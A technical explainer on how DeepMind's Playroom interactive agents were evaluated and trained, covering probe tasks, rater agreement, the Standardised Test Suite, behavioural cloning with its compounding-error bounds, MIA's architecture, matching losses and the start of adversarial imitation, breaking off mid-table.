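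In 2020 the team also tracked rough checks during training. One compared the first object the agent lifted with the first object the human solver had lifted in the same room. Another tested whether the coloured objects a setter agent mentioned were in the room. Both could mark good behaviour as bad. The first could do so because several objects may satisfy an instruction, and the second because "Is there a train in the room?" is a sensible question even when there is no train.

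### Six coded tests

The scripted probe tasks take more work to build but still run without human raters. The team typically ran each agent for 1,000 episodes per task. The table gives the rules and people's success rates in the 2020 Playroom.

| Task | Instruction or question | What the code counts as success | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Go near the X | The player comes within 1 metre of X in 30 seconds | 0.84 |
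| Lift | Lift an X | The player raises an X above 1 metre and picks up nothing else first | 0.93 |
| Position | Put an X near a Y | An X is within 1 metre of a Y at any moment | 0.65 |
| Colour | What colour is the X? | The player's first reply is on the list of accepted colours | 0.73 |
| Exist | Is there an X in the room? | The player's first reply is the correct yes or no | 0.80 |
| Count | How many X are there in the room? | The player's first reply is the correct number, from zero to five | 0.85 |

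A sensible person can fail under these rules. Someone who holds a ball 90 centimetres above the floor has lifted it by any ordinary standard but scores zero. Someone who puts a mug 1.2 metres from the bed may well think it is near the bed, and the vagueness of "near" is probably one reason Position has the lowest human score. The code can also be too generous, since a player who carries the mug past the bed on the way to somewhere else passes the Position test.

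Guessing raises some of the scores. The team trained one agent without camera input, and it scored 0.28 on Count because zero, one and two are the most common correct answers. The best agent of 2020 got the same score. The blind agent also scored 0.56 on Exist, where about half the correct answers are "yes". A Count score of 0.28 is therefore no evidence that an agent can count, and the team warned readers to compare scores with those of such baselines.

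Errors in the checks also mattered because the shift of up to 30% in the 2021 counting scores could have put one agent above another when neither had changed. The team did not publish the scores from before and after the shift.

A high probe score is weaker evidence of general ability when the agent has trained on the probes. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, agents that had trained on the probes still struggled with people's own requests.

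### People watching recordings

Only a person can judge the results of most of people's requests. In 2020 the team had its agents act as solvers alongside replayed human setters. These episodes could run in large batches, faster than real time. Raters skimmed a video of each episode, decided whether the solver had succeeded and, if so, marked the moment of success. The team collected about 10,000 rated episodes for each agent.

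The rating tool originally let people draw a curve showing how well the solver was doing throughout the episode. This was slow, and different raters drew inconsistent curves, so the team reduced the task to a yes or no with a time attached. It also trimmed each video to start at the setter's first words and end five seconds after the solver's first words, with a maximum length of one minute. Only the solver's first answer counted, so a solver who gave a wrong answer and then corrected it failed.

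Raters also judged setter agents, which were paired with a motionless partner instead of a solver. A request had to suit both the prompt and what the setter had already seen. A setter that typed "lift the blue teddy bear" without first looking around the room failed, even if the room contained a blue teddy bear.

A replayed setter cannot react, so the team left out the prompts to hand something over and to do two things in a row. The team found that the replayed setter got in the solver's way in very few episodes, for example by disturbing other objects, and that this could only lower an agent's score.

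In the main text of the 2020 paper, 87.6% of verdicts for human solvers and 91.88% for human setters matched the majority, but a table in the appendix swaps the two figures. Either way, about one verdict in ten went against the majority.

Agreement with the majority is a lenient measure because each verdict counts toward the majority it is compared with. If three people rated each episode by tossing a coin, 75% of their verdicts would match the majority. Agreement is also higher when nearly every episode has the same outcome. For the blind agent, which almost always failed as a solver, 98% of verdicts matched the majority. When the team calculated agreement separately for successful and failed episodes and averaged the two, the figure fell to 84%. For human solvers, this balanced figure was 87% or 88%, depending on which column of the table is correct.

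With this much disagreement, even a very good solver will rarely score 100%, and the team compared its agents with the human score of just over 90%.

### Live evaluation and its bias

In a live evaluation, a person plays the setter and the agent responds in real time. In 2020 the sessions followed the rules of the language games, and other people rated the recordings with the same tool as before. The team collected 27,895 rated episodes with four agents. The agents ranked in the same order as in the replayed episodes, with similar scores. The best agent scored 59% live and 57% in replay, perhaps because a live setter could step out of the agent's way.

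From 2021, the setters judged success themselves. In 2022, they played for five minutes, gave 3.5 instructions on average and then reported whether the interaction had been successful. The team also measured the time between an instruction and its completion, because a yes-or-no judgment does not distinguish an agent that needs ten seconds from one that needs a minute.

Live evaluation takes a lot of human time because each person can test only one agent at a time and cannot fast-forward the session. It is also noisy because no two sessions contain the same requests, and people may change what they ask for over the months of a project.

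A more serious problem is that setters adapt to the agent. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that they give easier instructions to weaker agents. After an agent fails to find a mug, for example, the setter might ask it to walk to the bed. This makes the gap between weaker and stronger agents look smaller than it is, and could even reverse the ranking of two agents that are close in ability.

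### The Standardised Test Suite

The Standardised Test Suite, or STS, gives every agent the same requests in the same situations. It works in four steps.

The team first picks a situation from recordings of people playing together. In one, the setter asked the solver to "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow". The software rebuilds that house and replays the episode up to the instruction. During the replay, the agent receives what the human solver saw and heard, but the recorded actions control its avatar. The agent has a memory, so it needs to have seen the rooms that the human solver had already walked through.

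Once the instruction is given, the agent takes control and continues alone. Raters later watch a recording of this continuation and mark it as a success or a failure. An agent's score is the proportion of its continuations that succeed. In the candle example, one continuation succeeded. In another, the agent picked up the yellow candle instead of the pillow, and in a third it touched a cushion instead of the candle.

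The original suite had 16 categories of request with ten situations in each. Every agent continued each situation ten times, because it may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. This gives 1,600 continuations per agent. If all 1,600 verdicts were independent, a score of 60% would have a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. But attempts at the same situation tend to succeed or fail together. If all ten always had the same outcome, the 1,600 verdicts would amount to only 160 independent ones, and the standard error would be 3.9 points. Small differences between agents may therefore be noise, although giving every agent the same situations removes some of it.

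To compare the cheaper measures with live evaluation, the team ranked its agents by each measure and calculated how well the rankings matched. Spearman's rank correlation does this with the formula

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. If two rankings of five agents differ only because two separate pairs of neighbours have swapped places, ρ is 0.8.

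The correlation with live evaluation was 0.46 for prediction loss, 0.64 for the probe tasks and 0.81 for the STS. In 2020 the team had been more optimistic about its proxy measures and reported that they generally ranked agents as people did. But those agents differed enormously, and some could not see or could not read instructions, so almost any test would have ranked them roughly correctly. By 2022 the team was choosing between variants that were probably much closer in ability and therefore harder to rank.

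The figure of 0.81 is hard to interpret exactly because live evaluation is itself noisy and overrates weak agents. Some of the disagreement between the two methods may come from errors in the live sessions.

The STS also took less than a sixth as many human hours as live evaluation, because nobody has to play the setter, the agents can run unattended, and raters can skip through the videos. DeepMind's blog post *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* compares the STS with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used for years to test image-recognition systems. People labelled ImageNet's photographs once, but they have to watch new continuations from each new agent. The team hoped to train networks to do the rating.

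### Why people scored 73%

The average human score on the STS was about 73%, while experts scored close to 100%. Almost all the situations were therefore solvable, and the low average was due more to the people who took part than to impossible requests. In 2022 the team reported that its agents had exceeded average human performance on some tests, including one of building towers. Because of the gap between average players and experts, an agent can do this and still perform much worse than a careful, practised player.

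### Frozen setters and harder tests

The setter in the STS stands still after the handover and does not answer the solver, so the suite cannot test conversation. Suppose the setter says "Put the ball in the box" in a room with a white ball and a red one. The team's 2022 guidance to raters treated "The white or the red one?" as a good response from a solver. In the STS, an agent that waited for a reply would fail while one that guessed might pass, so the suite favours guessing in cases where a useful assistant might ask.

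The method also requires a simulator that can restore a recorded situation exactly. With a physical robot, someone would have to put every object back before each of the ten attempts, and a human partner could not repeat every movement.

A fixed set of situations can also become too easy as agents improve. For its 2022 experiments, the team built a harder suite of 162 situations from episodes in which it had told setters to make requests they expected the agent to struggle with. These requests included building a tower out of tissue rolls and saying whether a bed is larger or smaller than a sofa.

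Two agents were trained by reinforcement learning on a reward learned from human judgements. One practised with replays of human setters, and the other with a setter agent trained to imitate people. They scored about the same in live sessions and on the original suite, but the one that practised with the setter agent did significantly worse on the harder suite.

The team concluded that the difficult situations accounted for the difference. If so, live evaluation missed a weakness, presumably because people in ordinary sessions seldom ask for things the agent does badly. The result does not show how often the weakness would affect normal use. The agent trained with replayed setters may also have had an advantage on this suite, which consists of people's own requests, because it had practised on such requests.

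## Copying human actions: behavioural cloning and the agent's design

Nearly all the agents the team tested learned at least partly by behavioural cloning, which adjusts the policy to make the action a person took at each moment of a recording more probable. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau used this method to train a neural network to steer a vehicle. The method is still widely used. *NitroGen* (2026), for example, describes a game-playing agent trained this way on 40,000 hours of gameplay video from more than 1,000 games.

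### The cloning loss

The team derived its training signal by comparing two probability distributions over trajectories. One, π\*, gives the probability that a person playing in the house produces a particular trajectory. The other, π, gives the probability that the agent would produce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart they are:

KL[π\* ‖ π] = E[ln π\*(o, a) − ln π(o, a)].

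Here (o, a) is a whole trajectory of observations and actions, and E is the average over the trajectories that people produce. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its first term depends only on human behaviour, so training the agent cannot change it. Training therefore minimises the divergence by maximising the average of ln π(o, a).

The probability of a trajectory depends on the house as well as on the player. It is a product with two factors for each moment t,

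π(o, a) = ∏ₜ p(oₜ | past) · π(aₜ | oₜ, past),

where "past" means all earlier observations and actions. The factor p belongs to the environment. It is the probability that the simulator shows the player observation oₜ after everything that has happened, and for a solver it also covers what the setter types. The other factor is the agent's policy. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so ln π(o, a) splits into a sum of ln p terms and a sum of policy terms. The ln p terms contain none of the numbers that training adjusts, which makes them another constant. What remains is the cloning loss:

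L = −E[Σₜ ln π(aₜ | o₀, …, oₜ)].

The team also left past actions out of the policy's inputs, except where they show up in later observations.

Because the environment's terms drop out, the team could train an agent without any model of how the house works. Raising the probability of the correct grab from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the loss by 0.25, however likely the next image was. The loss is lowest when the agent's probabilities match the proportions in which people acted. If three people in ten turn left in a given situation, the policy with the lowest loss turns left with probability 0.3.

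The agent never acts while it learns this way. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* describes this as both an advantage, because the agent needs no trial and error, and a drawback, because it cannot learn from its own experience.

### One action made of several choices

An agent can turn its gaze, walk and grab at the same time. If the network chose these components independently, it could combine them in ways that no person would. Suppose people going round a chair step left and right equally often, and always look the opposite way. With independent choices, the agent would look the way it stepped half the time.

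The 2020 agent therefore used an autoregressive policy, meaning that it made its choices in sequence and each choice depended on the ones before it. It first decided whether to move its gaze, then where to, then whether to press a key, then which key, and so on. The probability of the whole action is the product of the conditional probabilities of these choices.

The agent also chose each gaze movement in steps. It divided the range of possible mouse movements into nine squares, picked one, divided that into nine, and repeated this until it had made five choices. This procedure can select any of 9⁵ = 59,049 gaze movements without a separate network output for each.

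### Rare actions among many no-ops

The long idle stretches in the recordings could easily teach a network to stand still, and when people did act, a few actions such as walking forward dominated. To deal with the idle stretches, the team shortened every run of no-ops (steps with no action) to two before training. It also gave the network a separate part that determined, at each step, whether the agent would carry out the movement or word it had chosen. That part received a count of the steps since the last action, which is useful because the images during a pause look much alike.

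Language was rarer still, as a typical setter typed one sentence in an episode of about 2,000 steps. The recording stored the whole sentence when the setter pressed enter. The team spread the words over the following steps, one per step, so the agent had a word to predict on about six steps in 2,000. They also multiplied the language loss by 50, so that six words counted as much as 300 steps of movement.

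Even so, agents that learned only to predict actions remained poor at language however long they trained. The team suspected that the plentiful movement data shaped the shared parts of the network at the expense of language, that each batch held too few words to learn from, and that the optimiser (the procedure that updates the network) became insensitive to the rare language signal. It did not run experiments to distinguish these explanations. To improve language learning, it added training signals that apply at every step, such as the matching loss.

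### From pixels and words to a movement

A solver might be asked to "take the white robot and place it on the bed". Its camera image first passes through a ResNet, an image-recognition network, with 25 layers of small filters. The ResNet reduces the 96 × 72 pixels to a grid of 6 × 5 cells and describes each cell with a vector of 512 numbers.

The instruction has ten words. The software pads it to 16 places and looks up each place's vector in a learned table. Another 16 places hold the setter's prompt, which is blank for a solver, and one more vector holds the last word the agent typed. Two extra vectors collect results, bringing the total to 30 + 16 + 16 + 1 + 2 = 65.

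All 65 vectors enter a transformer, a network whose layers update each vector using a weighted mixture of the others. This lets the network combine language with vision, so the vector for "white" can draw on the image cell that contains the toy. After eight layers, the network joins the two collecting vectors to the average of the rest.

The result goes to an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next. The LSTM's output feeds several small networks, called heads, which produce the probabilities for walking, grabbing, looking, typing and doing nothing. The typing head uses the same word table as the input, so the agent represents "duck" the same way whether it reads the word or types it.

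A single network learned both roles. It received no explicit role label, but it could infer its role from whether it had a prompt, since only setters receive one.

### What cloning alone achieved

Raters who watched videos judged the 2020 agent, trained only by behavioural cloning, successful as solver in 20.12% of episodes. Versions without camera input or without language input succeeded in under 5%. The agent therefore used both inputs, but it gained little from combining them on the scripted probe tasks.

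| Probe task | Cloning only | Cloning without vision | Cloning without language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Lift | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Position | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Colour | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Exist | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Count | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The agent with visual input did hardly better than the one without it on the three kinds of question. It also did hardly better than the agent that could not read the instruction when the task was to put one object near another.

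In a simpler experiment that points to the same weakness, the team trained an agent by cloning on 40,498 successful episodes in which people put a named object on the bed. The agent learned to fetch objects and put them on the bed, but it seemed to choose them at random. When the cloning-only agent acted as setter, only 24% of the coloured objects it mentioned were in the room, compared with 87% for people. Copying actions had taught it how people move and what their sentences sound like, but it only weakly linked words to the things they name.

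### How small errors compound

Cloning has a second weakness that better object recognition would not fix. The cloning loss, like the prediction loss on held-out recordings, covers only situations that people reached. If a wrong turn leaves the agent in a corner where no recorded player stood, it is more likely to make another mistake and move further from the situations in its training data.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on how much worse a cloned policy can perform than the expert it copies. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert visits, and let the loss at each step be between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the policy's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most εT², and in some problems the extra loss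 does grow with the square of T.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the policy makes an average of 0.1 mistakes per episode. If each mistake affects only the step on which it happens, the extra cost is at most εT = 0.1. The quadratic bound is εT² = 10, a hundred times as large. If one mistake ruins every later step, it ruins about 50 steps on average, so the expected extra cost is about 5.

At the same error rate over the 1,650 steps of an average Playroom recording, εT is 1.65 and εT² is about 2,700, which is more than the 1,650 errors an agent would make by failing at every step. The quadratic bound is therefore informative at this length only if the error rate is below about 0.0006.

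The harm a mistake does depends on whether it can be undone. Ross and colleagues also proved a bound of uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. In the Playroom, u would be small for many movements, because a solver that walks past the bed can turn round. It would be large for answers to questions, because raters counted only the first answer. However, this better bound requires the error rate to hold in the situations the learner itself reaches, which cloning does not ensure.

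Theorists have since disagreed about how much of the quadratic growth is unavoidable. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid it, even if it can query the expert during training. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that some common assumptions are enough to avoid it. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which the Playroom team also used, and measured the imitator's error over whole trajectories instead of single steps. If an episode's total reward stays within a fixed range and the set of possible policies is not too complex, the number of demonstrations needed does not grow with episode length. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make the imitator worse.

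The Playroom fits these conditions fairly well, since raters gave one verdict per episode and the same network acted at every step. But the theory also assumes that the network can reproduce the expert exactly, which is doubtful for people, whose intentions are not in the recordings. Quadratic growth also remains possible when the expert acts partly at random and rewards add up over the episode, unless mistakes are recoverable.

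Errors in behavioural cloning can be worse for robots. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that error can grow exponentially with task length, and that longer demonstrations do not help. This is probably a smaller problem in the Playroom, where an avatar that looks slightly too far left stays off by the same small amount.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner acts, the expert labels the situations it reached with the right actions, and the next round of training includes those labels. In the Playroom this would have meant asking people for the correct action many times a second, and the team turned to adversarial imitation instead. A lighter version of the idea appears in current game agents. According to *Cortex* (2026), the developers of an agent called P2P trained it on more than 8,300 hours of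 recorded play and mixed in human corrections, which made up less than 1% of the labelled data.

### What MIA changed

For MIA, the 2021 agent, the team kept the overall sequence of image network, transformer, LSTM and heads, but rebuilt most of the parts.

| | 2020 agent | MIA |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors describing the image | 30 | 432 |
| Transformer layers | 8 | 4 |
| Language output | about 550 words, one per step | 4,000 word pieces, up to 25 per observation |
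| Roles learned | setter and solver | solver |
| Data from inside the simulator | used in training the best agents | none |
| Sets of movement actions per decision | 1 | 8 |

MIA trained only on images, text and recorded actions, without the simulator's information about which objects were in view.

Performance clearly fell when the team cut the finer image grid's 432 vectors back to 30 and kept the number of parameters at 57 million. To limit the computation needed for the larger grid, the team used the image vectors only as a source of information for the words and the two collecting vectors, and the transformer did not update the image vectors themselves.

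The largest change to movement was hierarchical control. The main network takes in one observation and passes its result to a second, smaller LSTM, which runs for eight steps and produces a set of movement actions at each before MIA receives its next observation. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* gives a rate of 3.75 observations a second, which implies 30 sets of actions a second and about a quarter of a second of movement between observations. The version without hierarchy observed and acted 15 times a second. It did clearly worse despite having more parameters (66 million), so a lack of capacity cannot explain the difference.

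### Why eight actions at a time might help

The team offered three explanations and did not test them against one another. First, neighbouring frames are almost identical but may require different actions, which makes learning harder, whereas images a quarter of a second apart differ visibly. Second, training could begin at any of the first eight observations of a recording, so each recording yielded several slightly different sets of examples. Third, the smaller network may have learned reusable movements, such as reaching for an object, which the main network only had to trigger.

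Roboticists now call a similar technique action chunking, and nearly all leading robot policies use it. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments relevant to all three explanations. On 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, policies that chose one action from the current image succeeded 68.9% of the time, and policies that carried out chunks succeeded 89.2% of the time. Policies that chose a new action at every step, but based it on an image several steps old, succeeded 94.0% of the time. These policies never carried out a stored sequence, so the gain on these tasks did not require reusable movements.

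Human pauses explain part of the result. People opening a drawer paused briefly at the handle before pulling. The image barely changes during the pause, so a policy given only the current image cannot determine whether to keep waiting. An image from before the pause is a better guide, because the demonstrators waited about as long each time. The Playroom team's first explanation is similar.

Chunking kept an advantage on some harder tasks. In a tool-hanging task, single-action policies succeeded 28.0% of the time, policies with a fixed delay 51.6% and chunked policies 75.2%. When Lazzati and colleagues ran the chunked policy one action at a time, with a random delay at each step, it reached 71.8%. They concluded that a chunked policy works like an ensemble, a group of predictors that is more reliable together than any one alone, because it learns to predict each action from several different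 earlier images. MIA's variable starting point would have had this effect too, which gives some support to the second explanation.

Pauses were probably less of a problem for MIA than for the robot policies, which had no memory, because MIA had an LSTM and hundreds of thousands of recordings.

Another explanation for why chunking works is that it limits compounding error. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues from control theory that chunking makes cloned policies more stable, so that errors need not grow exponentially. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) injected small errors into the actions of policies on twelve manipulation tasks. The errors did not reliably shrink, whether the policy finished its chunk or chose new actions straight away. This kind of stability is therefore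 unlikely to fully explain why chunking works.

### MIA's success with people

The abstract of the 2021 paper reports that MIA succeeded 75% of the time with cooperative people, but the results section reports that it succeeded in over 70% of live interactions, which was 75% of the rate people achieved in the same role. The second version is more plausible. If 70% is three-quarters of the human rate, people succeeded about 93% of the time, which matches the figure for human solvers in 2020.

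This result cannot be compared directly with the cloning-only agent's 20.12%, because MIA trained on more data with a matching loss, worked in a larger house, and was evaluated with live setters instead of video raters. In one fairer comparison, the team trained MIA on the 2020 Playroom recordings. Across the probe tasks, it beat the 2020 agent that combined cloning with additional losses by 20% on average, even though that agent had learned from the simulator's own data, so the new design accounts for part of the improvement. The paper does not specify whether the 20% is relative or in percentage points. The earlier agent averaged about 0.45, so MIA's average would be about 0.53 if the gain is relative and 0.65 if it is in percentage points.

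## Linking sight to words: the matching losses

Agents trained only by cloning moved and wrote like people, but they often went for the wrong object. The team therefore also trained the network to judge, at each moment of a solver's recording, whether the image and the instruction belonged together.

### Why copying actions leaves the link weak

Cloning teaches the meaning of words only indirectly, and the agent gets few chances to learn it. The 2020 agent trained on batches of 192 recorded sequences of 50 steps each, or 9,600 steps in all. At about six words in every 2,000 steps, fewer than 30 steps in a batch had a word for the network to predict. Grabs, when choosing the right object matters most, were also rare.

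Walking and looking fill far more of the recordings, but they may teach the network little about words. During training, the network receives the images that a person saw on the way to the white robot. Those images already show which way the person is heading, so the network can often predict the next step without using the instruction. When the agent acts alone, it has no person's route to follow and must rely on the instruction to know where to go. The team did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with the behavior of the agent that fetched objects at random and put them on the bed.

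Every room is also new, and the agent's own movements produce views that no recording contains. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* calls the right response to an unfamiliar sequence of images "nominally undefined", so the agent has to generalise from what it knows. It therefore helps if the network represents two views of a red robot similarly, even when their pixels differ greatly, and represents a red robot and a red rocket differently. Instructions are a good guide to these distinctions, because people name the objects that matter for what the solver does next.

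### The matching loss

A solver's recording pairs an instruction with images of someone carrying it out. A person who has been told to lift a red robot will soon have something red in the middle of the view. The team used this regularity by attaching a small classifier, D, to the pooled output of the transformer that mixes vision and language. D receives an image and an instruction and gives the probability that they come from the same episode. The matching loss is

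L = −(1/B) Σₙ Σₜ [ln D(vₙ,ₜ, lₙ,ₜ) + ln(1 − D(vₙ,ₜ, lₙ₊₁,ₜ))].

B is the number of episodes in the batch, vₙ,ₜ is the image at moment t of episode n, and lₙ,ₜ is the instruction the solver has at that moment. The first term pairs the image with its own instruction. The second pairs it with the instruction from the next episode in the batch, or from the first episode if the image comes from the last. The loss is low when D gives real pairs a high probability and mismatched pairs a low probability.

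Take a batch of three episodes and one moment from each, with invented values for D:

| Image | Its own instruction | D | Next episode's instruction | D | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A red robot in the middle of the view | Lift the red robot | 0.9 | Put three balls in a row | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Two balls side by side on the floor | Put three balls in a row | 0.8 | What colour is the bed? | 0.1 | 0.33 |
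| A bed with a red robot on it | What colour is the bed? | 0.6 | Lift the red robot | 0.5 | 1.20 |

The loss for the first row is −ln 0.9 − ln(1 − 0.2) = 0.33, and the average over the three rows is 0.62. A classifier that gave every pair a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 1.39, so this one has learned something.

Each image and each instruction appears once in a real pair and once in a false one, so the classifier can lower the loss only by learning which images and instructions go together, not by learning which are common. The third row is hard because the borrowed instruction also suits the image. Training still counts that pair as false, so some pairs labeled false are actually good matches.

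These errors do limited harm, because the classifier learns how much more often an image occurs with a given instruction than it does in general. The value of D that gives the lowest loss is

D = p(v | l) / (p(v | l) + p(v)),

where p(v | l) is the probability of the image in episodes with that instruction and p(v) is its probability across all episodes. Suppose a red object fills the middle of the view in 30% of images from episodes with the instruction "lift the red robot", but in only 3% of images overall. The best value of D for such an image is 0.30/0.33, or about 0.91. A bare wall is about equally likely whatever the instruction, so its best value is 0.5. To do well, the part of the network that processes images has to pick out the features that instructions talk about, and the training adjusts it to do so.

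The classifier takes the transformer's output as its input, before the LSTM that serves as the agent's memory. It processes one image at a time, so this loss does not directly train the agent to remember where it saw the robot.

### One sentence, many examples

A setter types an instruction once, but the solver receives it at every step until the next instruction arrives. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* calls such inputs "sticky". Because of them, the matching loss has text to use at every step except at the start of an episode, before the setter has written anything.

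In the Playhouse, each instruction took 39 seconds on average, during which MIA received about 146 observations. A sentence therefore produced about 146 matched pairs, instead of the one it would have produced if the words had appeared only when the setter sent them. Some of the extra pairs are poor examples. After putting the robot on the bed, for instance, the solver may look around the room while the old instruction is still among its inputs.

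The false pairs require an extra pass through the perceptual part of the network, but the team found that this slowed MIA's training by less than 1%. The paper does not break down the added time, but it is probably small because the network has already turned the batch's images and words into vectors for cloning, and shuffling those vectors makes the false pairs without processing the images again. The transformer still has to run a second time, which takes little compute because MIA's transformer does not update the image vectors. The classifier is small (MIA had 57 million parameters with the matching loss and 56 million without it), and MIA does not use it when acting.

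### The object-in-view loss

A solver sees the objects it handles up close, but a setter often mentions a toy on the far side of a crowded room. The team found that the matching loss alone did not teach agents to recognise such distant objects well enough to write sensible instructions, and they applied it only to solver recordings. So in 2020 they added an object-in-view loss, which used information from inside the simulator.

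The simulator knows which objects are in the camera's view and what colour they are. At each step, the training software picked a combination such as "yellow duck". Half the time it chose an object that was in view, and half the time one that was not. The network had to determine which was the case. It did so by comparing two vectors:

p = σ(m · ½(e_yellow + e_duck)).

Here e_yellow and e_duck are the agent's own vectors for the two words, and m is the output of a small network that takes the LSTM's input and output. The dot denotes the dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result into a probability. If the dot product is 2, then p is 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if a yellow duck is in view and 2.13 if there is none.

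The word vectors come from the table the agent uses to read and type, so anything the network learns here about "duck" can affect how it understands and writes instructions. Unlike the recordings, the exercise also gives the network a clear right answer at every step. The agent used the simulator's list only in training and had to rely on its camera image when it acted.

### The effect of both losses in 2020

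Adding the two losses to cloning raised the solver's success rate, as judged by raters, from 20.12% to 37.28%. When the same agent played both roles and both players had to succeed, the rate rose from 10.38% to 23.59%. These agents had no adversarial training, so the gain is due to the extra losses.

The probe tasks show where the improvement lay.

| Probe task | Cloning only | Cloning with both losses | Gain | People |
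|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| Colour | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Go | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Exist | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Count | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| Position | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

Lift and Colour improved most, and both depend on finding the one object that a word names. The gains on Count and Position are small enough that they could be partly noise, since the standard errors are reported only as below 0.03 for every score. Counting requires the agent to keep track of several objects around the room, which neither loss trains directly. Position requires it to find two objects and carry one to the other.

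The change in the setter is even clearer. The share of coloured objects mentioned by the setter agent that were in the room rose from 0.241 to 0.660, compared with 0.870 for people and 0.077 for an agent without camera input. The additional losses mainly made the setter's sentences fit the room, and its language otherwise hardly changed. Its sentences averaged 5.67 words before and 5.75 after, and a measure of vocabulary variety stayed at 5.8, slightly below the human 6.1.

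This measure favours the object-in-view loss, however, because it checks whether a named combination of colour and object exists, and the loss trains the network on the same kind of combination. A setter can name a blue duck that exists and still ask for something impossible, such as putting it under an object that is not there. The joint success rate is better evidence that the instructions improved, because people judged them, but it also depends on the solver.

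The published margins of error for the two solver success rates are about one percentage point. They reflect the number of rated episodes but not the variation between training runs. The team trained each version of the agent twice and used probe scores to choose one run and the point at which to stop it. A third run might have given a somewhat different result, but the 17-point gain is unlikely to be an accident of one run, because the setter's language and the probe scores also improved.

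### Two losses, one comparison

The 2020 experiments cannot show how much of the gain came from each loss, because the team added or removed both together. The appendix reports no agent trained with cloning and only one of the losses. In the simplified task of putting a named object on the bed, the agent with both losses did better than the agent with neither, but the team again reported no agent with only one.

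The improvement in the setter's language probably came mostly from the object-in-view loss, because the team introduced it for that purpose. The matching loss may also have contributed, because one network played both roles and could use as a setter what it had learned about robots as a solver. The source of the solver's improvement is less clear. Either loss could explain the large gain on Lift, and their effects might have overlapped, so that either one alone would have produced most of it.

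The object-in-view loss had a weight of 20 in the total and the matching loss a weight of 1, but that does not make the object-in-view loss 20 times as influential. Influence also depends on the size of each loss and of its gradients in the parts of the network that matter.

### Training without the simulator's list

MIA's results are more direct evidence about the matching loss, because the 2021 agent had no object-in-view loss. The team retrained MIA without the matching loss and reported a clear drop in performance, as it did for every other component it removed, but the text does not give its size. The difference of a million parameters was probably too small to cause the drop. Matching therefore helped an agent that had no object labels to learn from.

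Removing the labels matters for any claim that the method could train a robot in a real house. The matching loss needs only images, which a robot's camera records, and people's requests, which a microphone or keyboard can record. A real house has no simulator to list the objects in each image. The team suggested in 2020 that people could label images instead, with probably equivalent results. But the Playroom training recordings contain roughly 450 million images at 15 a second, before the team shortened the pauses. Labelling them all by hand would be impractical, so people would have to label a sample and train another network to label the rest, and that network would make mistakes that the simulator does not.

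MIA's success without the labels is good evidence that a solver can do without them. When trained on the same recordings, MIA also did better on the probe tasks than the 2020 agent that used both losses. But MIA also had a better network, so the comparison does not show that the labels were useless to the earlier agent. The comparison also does not cover the setter, the role for which the team introduced the object-in-view loss, because MIA learned only to be a solver. When the team trained setter agents again in 2022, it did not report how often the objects they mentioned were in the house.

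The team also used the matching loss in the discriminator of its adversarial training and in the 2022 reward model. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes keeping it in the agent's own training during reinforcement learning, with the same weight as the loss for cloning movements.

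## Learning by passing for human: adversarial imitation between two agents

A cloned agent can drift into situations that no recorded player reached, and cloning gives it no practice at getting back. In 2020 the team gave its agents this practice by having them act in the Playroom during training. A second network, the discriminator, rewarded them when what they saw resembled what a human player would have seen. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced this method, known as GAIL, by adapting a technique for generating realistic images.

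### The discriminator's loss and the agent's reward

The discriminator, D, receives a moment from an episode and gives the probability that a person was playing. Its loss has the same form as the matching loss:

L = −E_human[ln D(s)] − E_agent[ln(1 − D(s))].

Here, s is the situation at that moment. The first average runs over human recordings and the second over the agent's own episodes. The loss is low when D is high for people and low for the agent.

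Training repeats three steps. The agent plays some episodes, the discriminator trains on a mixture of those episodes and human recordings, and the agent then trains by reinforcement learning on the reward

r(s) = −ln(1 − D(s)).

Ho and Ermon defined D as the probability that the agent was playing, so their formulas look reversed.

For any given agent, the discriminator with the lowest loss is

D(s) = p_human(s) / (p_human(s) + p_agent(s)),

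where p_human(s) and p_agent(s) measure how often people and the agent are in situation s. Suppose a solver has to put the white robot on the bed, with these invented figures:

| What the solver sees | Share of people's time | Share of the agent's time | Best D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
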